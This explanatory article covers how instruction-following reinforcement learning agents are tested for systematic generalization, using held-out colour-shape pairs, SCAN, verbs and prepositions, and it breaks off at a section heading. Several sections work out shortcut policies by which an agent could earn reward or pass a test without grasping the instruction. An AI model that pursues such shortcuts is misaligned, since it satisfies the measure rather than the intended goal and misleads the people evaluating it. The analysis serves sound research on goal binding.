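# Systematic generalization of goals given in words to embodied reinforcement learning agents

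## Agents trained to follow written instructions, and how their use of words is tested

An instruction-following agent is a program that receives an instruction in words, such as "find a red ball", and a view of its surroundings, and learns through reward to carry out the instruction. The surroundings are usually simulated, either as a room seen in the first person or as a grid containing coloured shapes. Several research groups built such agents from 2017 onwards. They wanted machines that people could direct in ordinary language, and some also wanted to test an old claim about how neural networks, the layered systems of adjustable numerical weights on which these agents run, generalize. A person who knows the colour red and knows what a hat is can fetch a red hat the first time they are asked, but an agent that has learned "red" from red balls and "hat" from blue hats may or may not be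 able to. Whether it can depends on its *binding* of each word, meaning the tie between a word in the instruction and the object, attribute or action that the agent then pursues.

Instruction-following agents matter for AI safety because they help test whether reward can tie a goal to the concept the designers chose, rather than to something that merely accompanied it. Developers use reward to shape what AI systems pursue, but reward is given for whole outcomes. If the red ball that earns reward is always near the left-hand wall, an agent could learn to go to the wall rather than to the ball. Because the instruction names the chosen concept, an experimenter can separate that concept from the features that accompanied it and see which the agent follows.

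### Reinforcement learning with an instruction

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, here usually an image, and takes an action, such as a step forward or a turn to the left. Its *policy*, written π(a | observation), gives the probability of each action a given what the agent observes. Training is divided into *episodes*. In each episode the environment's program sets up a new scene, and the agent acts until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. At certain moments the program gives the agent a *reward*, which is a number, and training adjusts the policy to increase the rewards it receives. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as E[Σ λᵗ rₜ], the expected sum of the rewards r over the time steps t, with a discount λ between 0 and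 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

When an agent is trained to follow instructions, its policy takes the instruction as an additional input, π(a | observation, instruction), and the program rewards the agent when the object it reaches fits the words. *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding* (Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2017) uses this setup in the shooting game Doom. The agent receives one instruction at the start of an episode and a new image at every step. The scene contains five objects, one of which is correct. The agent gets a positive reward for reaching the correct object and a negative reward for reaching any other. The episode ends when the agent reaches an object or after 30 steps.

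In a simulation, a program can check whether an agent has followed an instruction, because the simulator records what every object is. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) makes this checking program an explicit part of its platform, a family of grid-world tasks with instructions in a small artificial subset of English. When the program finds that the agent has completed the instruction, the agent receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 n/n_max, where n is the number of steps it took and n_max is the number allowed. An agent that finishes in half the allowed steps therefore gets 0.55, and one that never finishes gets 0. The reward does not indicate which word in the instruction mattered. If the instruction is "go to the red ball", an agent that spends the episode beside a red box gets the same zero as one that spends it beside a blue ball or in a corner.

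An agent trained only to reach a red ball does not need words. Its goal is encoded in its weights, so a new goal requires new training. Chaplot and colleagues point out that earlier work in Doom learned a separate policy for each task in this way. An instruction-following agent uses one network for all its tasks and is given a goal with each episode. What it should do depends on both the instruction and the room it is in. "Go to the red object" may mean a red keycard in one episode and a red torch in the next.

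BabyAI includes both levels with a fixed goal and levels with a goal given in words. In its simplest level, a single object stands in an empty room, so an agent can succeed without using language. In another, the target is always the red ball, placed in a six-by-six room among objects of other kinds and colours. A third level keeps the same room and clutter, but the instruction names a different target from one episode to the next. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues counted the episodes that reinforcement learning needed to reach a 99% success rate. The fixed red ball took between 261,000 and 334,000 episodes, and the target named in words took more than three times as many, between 903,000 and 1,114,000. Not all of the difference comes from language, since the agent also has to learn to recognize more kinds of object.

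### The standard network

Most of these agents share a basic design. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) used a deliberately plain version of it in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*. Their network processes the instruction "find a red ball" as follows.

A convolutional network processes the image by sliding small filters across it and recording where each filter responds. Three layers of this turn the raw pixels into a grid of features, which the program flattens into one long list of numbers. A second network, an LSTM (long short-term memory), processes the instruction one word at a time. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network, which keeps a running state and updates it with each new word. The final state, a list of 128 numbers, represents the whole instruction. The program then joins the two lists end to end.

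The joined list goes into another LSTM, which serves as the agent's memory. The agent needs a memory because an object it saw a moment ago may now be behind it. At every step, the LSTM produces a probability for each available action. Hill and colleagues' 3D room offers 26 actions, including looking up, moving left, and gripping an object while turning. The LSTM also produces a *value*, a single number that estimates how much reward is still to come and is used only for learning. Training makes the agent's actions more probable when an episode turns out better than the estimate, and less probable when it turns out worse. This method is called actor-critic, where the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. Many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel and send it to one central learner, which updates all the weights together, from the image filters to the part that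 processes the words.

No part of the design is built specifically to represent "red". Hermann and colleagues, whose agent has much the same structure, feed in each word only as its index in a dictionary, so before training the word "red" is no more closely linked to the colour than the word "ladder" is. The design also doesn't force the network to treat the two words of "red ball" separately. The final state of the language network is one block of numbers for the whole phrase, and the later layers could learn entirely unrelated responses to the blocks for "red ball" and "blue ball".

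How the words are encoded can also limit what an agent can learn. For many of their tasks, Hermann and colleagues replaced the LSTM that read the instructions with a sum of the word vectors, because it trained faster. A sum loses word order. This doesn't matter for "red ball", but it makes "the red object next to the green object" identical to "the green object next to the red object", so they went back to the LSTM for tasks that depend on order.

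### Systematicity, and the dispute over whether networks have it

The question of whether a network will learn separate words when it could learn each phrase as a unit is part of a much older debate. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that human thought is *systematic*, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is "intrinsically connected" to the ability to understand certain others. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A tourist who memorizes one page but not the next may be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, which never happens to a native speaker.

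Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that each part makes about the same contribution wherever it occurs. Anyone who has the parts and a way of combining them can therefore form all the combinations. As they described the neural networks of the 1980s, the weights tracked how often things had occurred together, and nothing guaranteed that a network able to represent one arrangement could represent the reverse. They concluded that the mind is not such a network, or that a network is at most the hardware on which a system of symbols runs. They also applied the argument beyond language. They thought it would be very odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

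This thesis was more about explaining behaviour than about behaviour itself. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) make this point against much of the recent literature in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They imagine minds whose language has only four sentences, formed by putting either of two names on each side of one verb. Such a mind could store the four sentences as a list and never make a mistake, but the list would not explain why all such minds have all four sentences and not three. *Systematic generalization* is the narrower notion that experiments can measure. It means correctly handling new combinations of parts that the learner has already met in other combinations. A survey, *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), also distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic internal representations. The experiments on instruction-following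 agents test behaviour. A high score shows that the agent acts as it would if it had bound each word separately, but does not show how the network does so.

After thirty years of argument with mixed results, Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced a new test in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their data set, SCAN, pairs commands with sequences of actions. "Jump thrice" goes with JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" with a left turn followed by a jump. Thirteen words yield 20,910 commands, each with one right answer. Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks, of the kind that then led machine translation. The networks learned from commands paired with the correct outputs, without a visual scene or reward.

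The results depended almost entirely on how the commands were divided between training and test. When a random fifth of the commands was set aside for testing, the best network got 99.8% of them right. When the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, the best score fell to 20.8%. The experiment that drew the most attention was also the closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's own reasoning. In training, the networks were given "jump" many times but only by itself, and "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. They were then tested on commands such as "jump twice" and "jump left and run", and the best configuration got 1.2% of them right.

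Lake and Baroni also tested "turn left", which, like "jump", appeared in training only as a command on its own, and the best network scored 90.3%. They suggest that it did well because the left-turn action appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen the action combined with others even though it had never seen the phrase "turn left" combined with other words. The jump action appeared only in the answer to "jump". Adding eight composed "jump" commands to training brought the score on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 brought it to 88.4%. A network that had learned the general rule would not have needed 32 examples. Even the network that did well on "turn left" was inconsistent. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined, it carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

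These figures revived the dispute because they came from the networks whose success in translation had seemed to make it obsolete, and because the same type of network could score almost perfectly or fail almost completely depending on the test items. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that success on SCAN does not necessarily show strong generalization. Lake and Baroni themselves acknowledged that the "jump" condition may be too opaque, since the network has little evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested networks on new combinations of words they already knew from other combinations, and reported considerable generalization.

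Later work has not settled the dispute. Being a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is not enough to pass the "jump" test. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), small transformers trained from scratch got every test sequence wrong. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% on SCAN from a system built for the purpose, which was trained on randomly generated grammars and not on SCAN itself. Lake and Baroni (2023) had taken a similar approach in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a network on a long stream of small artificial languages and declared Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge met. Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested that network on 100 new phrases from the language Lake and Baroni had used to evaluate it. It solved 51 of them regardless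 of which words stood for which colours, and it never solved 25. It also could not learn a rule that repeats an item nine times, after training on rules with outputs of two to eight items.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that large modern networks combine ideas about as well as people do when both are held to the same standards, and that people are less systematic than the classical argument supposes. They agree, however, that new architectures alone do not settle the matter, because a network can train on perfectly systematic data and still not generalize systematically. If that is right, it is more useful to ask which training conditions produce systematicity than whether neural networks have it. Hill and colleagues had already framed the question this way in 2019. They suspected that SCAN's bare strings of symbols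 partly caused the failures, and that an embodied agent in a room full of visible objects might do better.

### Held-out combinations

To find out, experimenters give the agent new instructions made up of familiar words. They usually do this by keeping certain pairings of known words, called *held-out combinations*, out of training and using them only in the test. The colour-and-shape task of Hill and colleagues is an example.

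They split ten colours and ten shapes into groups of eight and two. The larger colour group contains black, magenta, blue, cyan, yellow, grey, pink and orange, and the smaller contains red and green. The larger shape group contains tv, ball, balloon, cake, can, cassette, chair and guitar, and the smaller contains hat and ice lolly. The hundred possible pairings of colour and shape fall into four blocks, one for each combination of colour group and shape group.

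| | Tv, ball, balloon, cake, can, cassette, chair, guitar | Hat, ice lolly |
|---|---|---|
| Black, magenta, blue, cyan, yellow, grey, pink, orange | 64 pairs, training | 16 pairs, training |
| Red, green | 16 pairs, training | 4 pairs, test only |

Training thus uses 64 + 16 + 16 = 96 pairs. The test uses the other four: red hat, green hat, red ice lolly and green ice lolly. By then the agent has followed instructions about red things of eight shapes and hats of eight colours, but no instruction has combined "red" with "hat". The test is *zero-shot*, meaning that the agent gets the new instruction with no further learning. This is easier than SCAN's "jump" condition, where "jump" had not appeared in any combination during training. The test is also narrow, since it covers only four phrases however many episodes it runs for.

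In each episode the agent faces two objects, a target that fits the instruction and a *distractor* that does not. Hill and colleagues chose distractors that share one attribute with the target, so a red hat might appear beside a red ice lolly or a green hat. In each condition they trained five copies of the agent that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. The spread between the copies' results gives some idea of how much a result depends on luck.

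The distractor should also be as unfamiliar as the target. Suppose an agent is told to find a red hat placed beside a blue hat, and the blue hat has been a target many times but the red hat never has. An agent that merely tends to match new phrases with unfamiliar objects would walk to the red hat and succeed without understanding "red". Hermann and colleagues prevented this in their own colour-and-shape experiment by keeping the held-out pairings out of the training scenes altogether, even as distractors, and drawing both test objects from the held-out set. Both objects were then equally unfamiliar, so the agent could not choose between them by elimination.

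### What a shortcut would score

Choice by elimination is a *shortcut*, a rule that earns reward without using the full meaning of the instruction. Other shortcuts are cruder and easier to overlook, but the score each would earn can be calculated when two objects are in view. Hill and colleagues state that some distractors shared the target's colour and others its shape, but they do not give the proportions. The figures below are therefore calculated rather than taken from their results, on the assumption that half the distractors share the target's colour and half its shape, and that the agent always ends up at one of the two objects.

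A policy that ignores the words picks the right one of the two objects 50% of the time. A policy that uses only the colour word goes to any red object when told to find a red hat. It always succeeds if the distractor is a green hat, but has to guess if the distractor is a red ice lolly. Each kind of distractor appears half the time, so the policy scores ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. By the same reasoning, a policy that uses only the shape word also scores 75%.

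More generally, if a share p of the distractors have the target's colour and the rest have its shape, the colour-only policy scores 1 − p/2 and the shape-only policy scores ½ + p/2. The higher of these scores is lowest when p is one half, so an even mixture is the strictest test of such policies that two objects can provide. Even with that mixture, a policy that uses only one of the two words is right in three trials out of four.

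Choosing distractors less carefully makes the test much weaker. If the experimenter picked the distractor at random from the other 99 pairings, only nine would share the target's colour, so the colour word alone would nearly always be enough to identify the target. If the distractor were picked at random from the three other held-out pairings, it would share the target's colour one time in three.

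| Policy | Half share colour, half share shape | Random choice from the other 99 pairs | Random choice from the other 3 held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the words | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Uses the colour word only | 75% | 95% | 83% |
| Uses the shape word only | 75% | 95% | 83% |
| Uses both words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Balancing the rewards removes only some of these shortcuts. Hermann and colleagues set rewards, where they could, so that an agent acting at random had an expected reward of zero, to stop agents from succeeding without using the words. With +1 for the right object and −1 for the wrong one, a policy that ignores the instruction averages zero. But the colour-only policy, which is right three times in four, averages 0.5, half the maximum. Training has to move the agent beyond that policy, and it can do so only through the trials where colour alone fails.

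High accuracy on the training pairs rules out a one-word rule for those pairs, but the agent could still have memorized each phrase as a whole. It could in principle learn 96 separate responses and get every training trial right. Given "red hat", which it was not trained on, it might respond as it would to the nearest phrase it knows. If that is "red ball", it will look for something red, and if it is "blue hat", something hat-shaped. Either way it would score about 75% on the held-out pairs under the even mixture without combining the two words.

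A test score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the best shortcut would have scored on the same trials. Scores are usually compared with chance, which is too low a standard. An agent may score 75%, halfway between guessing and perfection, by attending to only one word. In a 3D room, Hill and colleagues' agents averaged 97% on the four held-out pairs. No one-word rule scores close to that when the distractors are evenly mixed, but if they were picked at random from all the other pairings, an agent that had never learned to use the shape word would have scored only two points lower.

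## New pairings of colour and shape words, and words learned outside the rewarded task

Two years before Hill and colleagues tested their four pairs, Hermann and colleagues ran a similar test with a much larger vocabulary. Their agents worked in DeepMind Lab, a 3D simulator with a first-person view, and chose between two objects in a room. The simulator had 40 shape words, from "tv" to "zebra", and 13 colour words, giving 520 possible pairs.

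### Learning words from phrases alone

Some agents trained on single words ("ladder", "blue") as well as two-word phrases. Others trained only on phrases, so they had to infer what each word means from combinations such as "blue ladder", "blue hat" and "pink ladder". Both groups then took the same test on held-out pairs.

Both groups could follow the new phrases, but the phrases-only group learned to do so from fewer training instances. Hermann and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information in an episode, since finding a blue ladder teaches the agent something about both words, while finding "blue" teaches it about only one. An agent therefore does not need a separate lesson for each word if the words appear in enough different phrases.

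They probably held out 20 pairs, or about 50 if the caption of their results figure is correct, but their description is ambiguous. They list five shapes (ice lolly, ladder, mug, pencil and suitcase) and four colours (red, magenta, grey and purple), and state that training left out the combinations containing them. If this means every pair with at least one listed word, training kept 35 × 9 = 315 of the 520 pairs, or 61%. If it means only pairs made of two listed words, training left out 5 × 4 = 20 pairs and kept 96%. The caption gives about 90%, which fits neither reading, and their appendix lists the vocabulary but not the pairs. The first reading can hardly be right, because the phrases-only agents would then never have seen "red" or "ladder" and could only have guessed at "red ladder". The caption also gives "blue ladder" as an example of a training phrase, which the first reading would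 exclude.

The size of the test set matters because both objects in a test episode came from it. If there were 20 pairs and the program picked the distractor at random from the other 19, four of those 19 would share the target's colour and three would share its shape. A policy that used only the colour word, guessing when both objects had the same colour, would succeed in 1 − ½ × 4/19 = 89% of trials. One that used only the shape word would succeed in 92%. Hermann and colleagues present their results as learning curves, averaged over the best five of 16 settings of the training parameters. They do not report separate results for trials in which the two objects shared a colour or a shape. Only those trials can show whether an agent used both words.

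Hermann and colleagues also tested whether comparative words carry over to new objects. The agent faced two objects of the same shape, and the instruction was "larger" or "smaller". After training on ten shapes, such as balls and hats, the agents were almost perfect on five new ones, such as ladders and pencils. For "lighter" and "darker", the two objects differed in shade, for example light blue and dark blue. After training on seven colours, the agents did significantly better than chance on four new ones but still made mistakes. The researchers suggest that a few colours are not enough to learn what people count as lighter when the image encodes each colour as amounts of red, green and blue. Size may be easier because, for every shape, the larger of two similar objects at the same distance fills more of the image.

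### Prediction alongside reward

These agents learned from other training signals as well as reward. In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues gave agents one-word instructions drawn from 59 words for shapes, colours, patterns, relative sizes and relative shades. Agents trained on reward alone had learned nothing after millions of episodes, even with the best five of 16 parameter settings. They received a reward at most once an episode, after a long series of actions.

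Agents did learn the words once the researchers added *auxiliary objectives*, which are extra prediction tasks that the network trains on alongside reward. They learned fastest with four of these at once. One trains the network to predict upcoming rewards, another retrains its value estimate on stored experience, and the other two concern what the agent sees and reads.

One of them is to predict the next image. The agent's image network turns the current view, 84 by 84 pixels, into a grid of features. Another set of weights turns the agent's action into a list of numbers, which the program multiplies, number by number, with a transformed copy of the features. A deconvolutional network, which works like the image network in reverse, builds a picture from the result. The error is the average squared difference between this picture and what the agent actually sees next. Training reduces the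 error by adjusting all these weights, including those of the image network, which the policy also uses. If the agent turns left, a red ball in the middle of its view shifts to the right. The network can draw the ball in its new place only if the features record that something red and round was in the middle. The agent can learn from this error at every step, even if it never reaches an object.

The other task is to predict the instruction from the view. The same image network processes the current view, and a further layer reduces its features to a list of 128 numbers, z. The agent also stores a list of 128 numbers for each word w, written e_w here, and uses it whenever it reads that word. The program scores every word in the vocabulary by how well its list matches the view, e_w · z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

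p(w | image) = exp(e_w · z) / Σ exp(e_v · z), where the sum runs over all words v.

The error is −log p(w | image) for the word w in the instruction, so training makes that word more probable given that image. When the instruction is "hat", the room contains a hat and one other object, which varies between episodes. Over many episodes, the hat is the object these rooms share, so the list for "hat" comes to match the features of hats.

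None of this requires reward. Word prediction could tie "hat" to hats before the agent had received any reward, and reward would then only need to teach the agent to walk to whatever matches the instruction. The experiment does not prove this account, because prediction and reward ran together throughout training. But if it is right, the success of these agents is weaker evidence about reward than it first appears, because reward would have attached the agent's behaviour to a concept that another training signal had already singled out and named.

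### What an agent records when reward does not require it

In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) separated the two influences more cleanly. Their agents explored a 3D room with objects of 50 shapes and ten colours, and earned a reward for each object they visited, but received no words. The researchers then trained a separate network to answer questions such as "What shape is the red object?" from the agent's memory. This training did not change the agent, so the network could answer only if the agent had recorded the relevant facts.

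| Training of the agent | Shape questions answered correctly | Colour questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 4% | 10% |
| Reward, and telling real future views from views in other episodes | 6% | 8% |
| Reward, and generating future views pixel by pixel | 72% | 81% |
| No view of the room (question only) | 4% | 10% |

All the agents explored well, but only those that generated future images stored shapes and colours in a form the question-answering network could use. Adding layers to this network did not help with the agents trained only on reward. Das and colleagues also left some colour-shape pairs out of the network's training questions. With the image-generating agents, the network still answered questions about these pairs well above chance, so these agents' memory probably stored colour and shape at least partly separately.

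The reward in this experiment did not depend on colour or shape, so training on reward alone gave the agent no incentive to represent either. The results therefore show that an agent can learn a concept through prediction before it needs that concept to earn reward, but they do not show that training on reward cannot produce one.

Later researchers gave prediction a larger role. Lin, Du and colleagues built Dynalang (*Learning to Model the World With Language*, 2023), an agent that learns to predict what it will see and read and what reward it will receive. It then trains its policy on predicted sequences of events. If Dynalang reads "the book is in the bedroom" and later sees the book there, it can learn the connection without a reward linking the two. According to *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), researchers have also used this approach for agents that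 observe and act through text.

Prediction does not guarantee generalization, however. In *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, Nguyen and Lee (2025) retrained Dynalang on a grid game with a written manual that describes which figure carries a message, which should receive it and which is an enemy. Dynalang won almost none of the new games. Their own agent, which has a built-in step that matches each figure to its sentence in the manual, won every new game at the easiest stage and 52% at a stage where the figures moved in new combinations. This agent did not reconstruct images, but the figures in this game are plain symbols, so there was little to learn from their appearance.

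### Words learned from answers and used in commands

An agent can have a concept and still be unable to pursue it, and Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018) tested for this directly in *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*. Their world, XWORLD, is a seven-by-seven grid with walls and up to five objects. The agent earns reward for carrying out commands such as "Please go to the apple". It also gives one-word answers to questions such as "What is the color of the apple?", and training supplies the correct answers. The vocabulary includes 119 object words, 8 colour words and 9 words for spatial relations.

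Yu and colleagues ran two tests. The first, like the earlier experiments, used new pairs of familiar words. During training, they left some pairings of an object word with a colour, a spatial relation or another object out of all commands and questions. The second test used object words that were new to commands and questions, because the agent had met them only as answers. For example, they told it to go to the watermelon after it had met the word "watermelon" only as the answer to a question.

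| Test | Commands carried out | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No words or pairs held out | 90.5% | 99.7% |
| Half of the word pairs held out | 84.3% | 97.8% |
| Half of the object words met only as answers | 85.2% | 97.7% |
| 90% of the object words met only as answers | about 60% | 83% |

With half of the words held out, the agent did about as well on new words as on new pairs. It had never earned a reward for going to a watermelon, yet it went to one when told to. This tests whether a goal can attach to a chosen concept more directly than any test of new pairings does, because the agent had never been rewarded for any part of that goal.

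The result depended on how Yu and colleagues built the network. Each word has a list of numbers u, each cell of the grid has a list of visual features h, and the match between them, h · u, measures how strongly the word applies to that cell. When the agent reads a command, it computes this match for every cell to map where the named object is. The part of the network that chooses movements receives this map and a map of the obstacles, but never the words. When the agent answers a question, it finds the cell in question and picks the word that best matches the features there. Both tasks use the same list u, so learning to answer "watermelon" adjusts the numbers that later locate the watermelon in a command. The agent can then reach it because it has already learned to walk to a marked cell.

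Other networks trained on the same tasks did not transfer words in this way. Yu and colleagues compared theirs with two that did almost as well on ordinary commands. With only an eighth of the object words held out, these two networks' success on commands containing those words dropped by up to 80%. They did much better on new pairs. When told to go to the cell between two named objects, one of them looked for any two objects with a gap between them, without identifying either.

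The same contrast appeared in 3D. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning*, trained agents in Doom to follow instructions and answer questions. No training instruction contained "red" or "pillar", although the questions did. In the test, the agents had to follow instructions such as "Go to the red pillar" in a room with five objects, where guessing succeeds 20% of the time. A network with one image channel reserved for each word succeeded 86% of the time. None of the other networks exceeded 33%, although many of them were nearly perfect on the training tasks. The others included the standard design, which joins the image and the instruction end to end, and a network that used the gated attention of the earlier Doom work. In these two experiments, a word learned in one task became available for another only when the designers had made both tasks use the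 same representation of the word.

An agent can also use words learned in pretraining, outside the rewarded task. Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, placed an agent in a 3D room with one target and three distractors, using five colours and five shapes. In one experiment the agent read its instructions through CLIP, a network that had already learned to match images with their captions. When tested on instructions with five colour words it had not met in training, such as "cyan prism" and "purple cube", it averaged a reward of 6.9 out of a possible 10. The familiar shape word may explain part of this score, since it is enough to find the target whenever no distractor has the same shape. CLIP also sped up learning of ordinary colour-shape pairs, while BERT, a network pretrained only on text, slowed it down compared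 with a simple code for each word.

Transfer between tasks also occurs in current robot policies. *VLingNav* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that outputs movements and is built on a pretrained vision-and-language network. The model learned to follow moving targets described in words. In real-world trials it also followed targets specified with a picture, although its training for that task had not included picture goals. The researchers attribute this to training one shared network on several navigation tasks.

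### Single words first, then phrases

Knowing some words also makes it easier to learn others. Hermann and colleagues taught 20 new shape words to agents that already knew 20 others, to agents that knew only "ball" and "tv", and to untrained agents. The agents that knew two words learned the new ones faster than the untrained agents, presumably because they could already move around and tell objects apart. Those that knew 20 words learned faster still.

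In their main experiment with the five colours and five shapes, Lin and colleagues tested whether the order of lessons matters. They trained the agent on 20 of the 25 pairs and held out the other five, which included each colour and each shape once. The agent got +10 for reaching the target and lost points for touching other objects, hitting walls or running out of time. They counted a task as learned when the agent's average reward reached 9.

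Agents that started with pairs took 67,400 episodes to reach this level on the training pairs and 94,800 on the held-out ones. Other agents first learned to follow single words, where "black" meant any black object and "cube" a cube of any colour. They then needed only 600 episodes with pairs to do as well on the training pairs and 5,500 on the held-out ones. Lin and colleagues describe this as learning 100 and 20 times faster, respectively. But the single-word stage had taken 168,000 episodes, so the two stages together took longer than starting with pairs.

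The benefit was clearer for three-word phrases, which no agent had trained on. "Red sphere cylinder", for example, means a red sphere and a red cylinder standing together. Lin and colleagues divided the phrases by whether their colour-shape pairs overlapped with the training pairs.

| Training | Average reward, familiar pairs | Average reward, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | −29.15 | −36.48 |
| Single words only, 168,000 episodes | 1.19 | −4.02 |
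| Pairs only, 67,400 episodes | 2.84 | −5.10 |
| Pairs only, 168,600 episodes | −8.27 | −23.2 |
| Single words, then pairs, 168,600 episodes | 5.49 | 5.55 |

The agents that learned single words and then pairs did best, but their score of 5.5 was well below the level that counted as having learned a task. Longer training does not explain their advantage, since agents trained for the same number of episodes on pairs alone did much worse. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only three agents, but the gaps between conditions are large.

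The agents trained only on pairs also did badly on single words. After 168,600 episodes, well after such agents had mastered the held-out pairs, they averaged −8.0 on single words from familiar combinations and −2.1 on those from new ones. An agent can therefore pass a test on new pairs without being able to act on "red" by itself. One possible reason is that the agent received colour and shape through two separate slots, and a single word left one slot empty, which had never happened in training. The separate slots also partly split the phrase in advance. Hermann and colleagues tested their phrases-only agents on new pairs, so their results do not show whether those agents could have followed a single word.

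Lin and colleagues describe no auxiliary objective, so reward alone was apparently enough to teach their agents ten words. The failure of reward alone with 59 words in 2017 was therefore specific to that setting. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) also reports that rewarding only the final output improves how language models handle new combinations. However, language models have usually already learned a great deal by predicting text, so this is not a case of learning from reward alone.

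### Determiners and prepositions

In a follow-up study, *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments*, Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025) extended the approach from colour and shape words to determiners and prepositions, teaching agents eight of each. "Few", for instance, meant two or three objects and "many" meant seven to nine, while "this" and "that" depended on the distance to a human figure in the room. The prepositions included "above", "behind" and "between", in instructions such as "green capsule on red cube". The agents again chose among four options, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

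The appendix describes a split of 75% for training and 25% for testing, and its tables show 10 of the 40 combinations of a shape with a determiner held out, and 10 of the 40 with a preposition. But the instruction counts in the main text give a split of 80% and 20%, with 160 training and 40 test instructions for determiners, and 4,800 and 1,200 for prepositions.

Agents generalized to held-out instructions with determiners whether or not they learned the determiners in stages. Those trained on all eight determiners at once succeeded in 77.5% of held-out trials, close to the 80% at which training stopped. Starting with four and then adding the rest cut training from 870,000 episodes to 770,000 and left the held-out score almost unchanged, at 79%. However, agents learned prepositions only when these were introduced in stages. Those that began with two or four prepositions reached about 76%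 on held-out instructions. Agents trained on all eight at once had still not learned the training instructions after 3.5 million episodes, and scored 24.8% on the held-out ones.

The preposition task tested relations instead of quantities and also had 30 times as many training instructions. Either difference could explain the failure, so it does not show that relations are harder to bind than quantities. The agents could also have scored 76% without learning every preposition. One of the three distractors always matched the target's colours and shapes but usually not its preposition, so a policy that ignored prepositions would be right about half the time. An agent that used four of the eight prepositions perfectly and ignored the others would score about 75%. Lin and colleagues give only the average over all eight, and the same uncertainty applies to the determiners.

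They also combined both kinds of word in instructions such as "a red cube above many black cubes", which allowed 160,000 combinations. Agents that had learned the prepositions in stages succeeded in 53% of trials after 100,000 further episodes on the combined task. That is about twice the success rate of guessing, but the agents had practised on instructions of the same form, so the result is not zero-shot.

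## Verbs and negation applied to new objects

Colour and shape words describe what an agent sees. A verb such as "lift" names something the agent has to do, and "not" changes what the rest of the phrase refers to. Hill and colleagues tested whether an agent can apply verbs and negation to objects it has never practised them on. Their agent can pick up, move and stack everyday objects in a room with simulated physics, built with the Unity game engine.

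The agent has 26 actions. Nine move its body or gaze or do nothing, nine do the same while gripping, and eight turn a held object, push it away or pull it closer. The agent drops an object as soon as it takes an action that does not include gripping, so lifting something requires an unbroken run of gripping actions. A well-trained agent needs about 20 actions to find a toothbrush in this room, compared with six in a similar grid world. Lifting or placing something takes around 50.

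For the agent, finding a helicopter means coming within two metres of it and looking steadily at it for five time steps without lifting it. Lifting the helicopter means holding it more than half a metre above the floor for two seconds.

### Lifting objects the agent had only looked at

In the lifting experiment, the agent learned to find 43 kinds of object but to lift only 31 of them. Those 31 were mostly household goods, such as mugs, pencils, scissors and sponges. The other 12 were mostly toy vehicles, including a boat, a bus, a helicopter and a train. Each episode had a target and one distractor, and it ended without reward if the agent found or lifted the distractor. In the test, Hill and colleagues told the agent to lift the 12 kinds of object it had been trained only to find, and it did so with near-perfect accuracy.

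In a variant of the experiment, the agent learned to lift all 43 kinds of object, but only from instructions that gave a colour, such as "lift a green object". It learned the objects' names from "find" instructions. Before the test, the agent had practised lifting helicopters but had never received an instruction that combined "lift" with "helicopter". Only the phrase was new, whereas in the main experiment the agent had never lifted that kind of object either. Accuracy was again near-perfect.

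Hill and colleagues conclude that the agent learned a general notion of lifting and tied it to the word "lift". The evidence that it tied the notion to the word is weaker, because an agent could succeed without using the verb. It could walk to whatever object the instruction names, look at it for five steps and then pick it up. When the instruction is "find", this agent would get its reward before touching the object, and when the instruction is "lift", looking first would delay the reward by only a few steps. Under the rules as Hill and colleagues describe them, it would succeed at every training and test instruction.

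The agent has only a slight reason to do better, because later rewards count for a little less. A stricter test would penalize lifting an object when the instruction was only to find it. The experiment shows that an agent can recognize an object from one task and use a skill on it that it learned with other objects, but not that the verb triggered the skill.

### Placing objects on a bed or a tray

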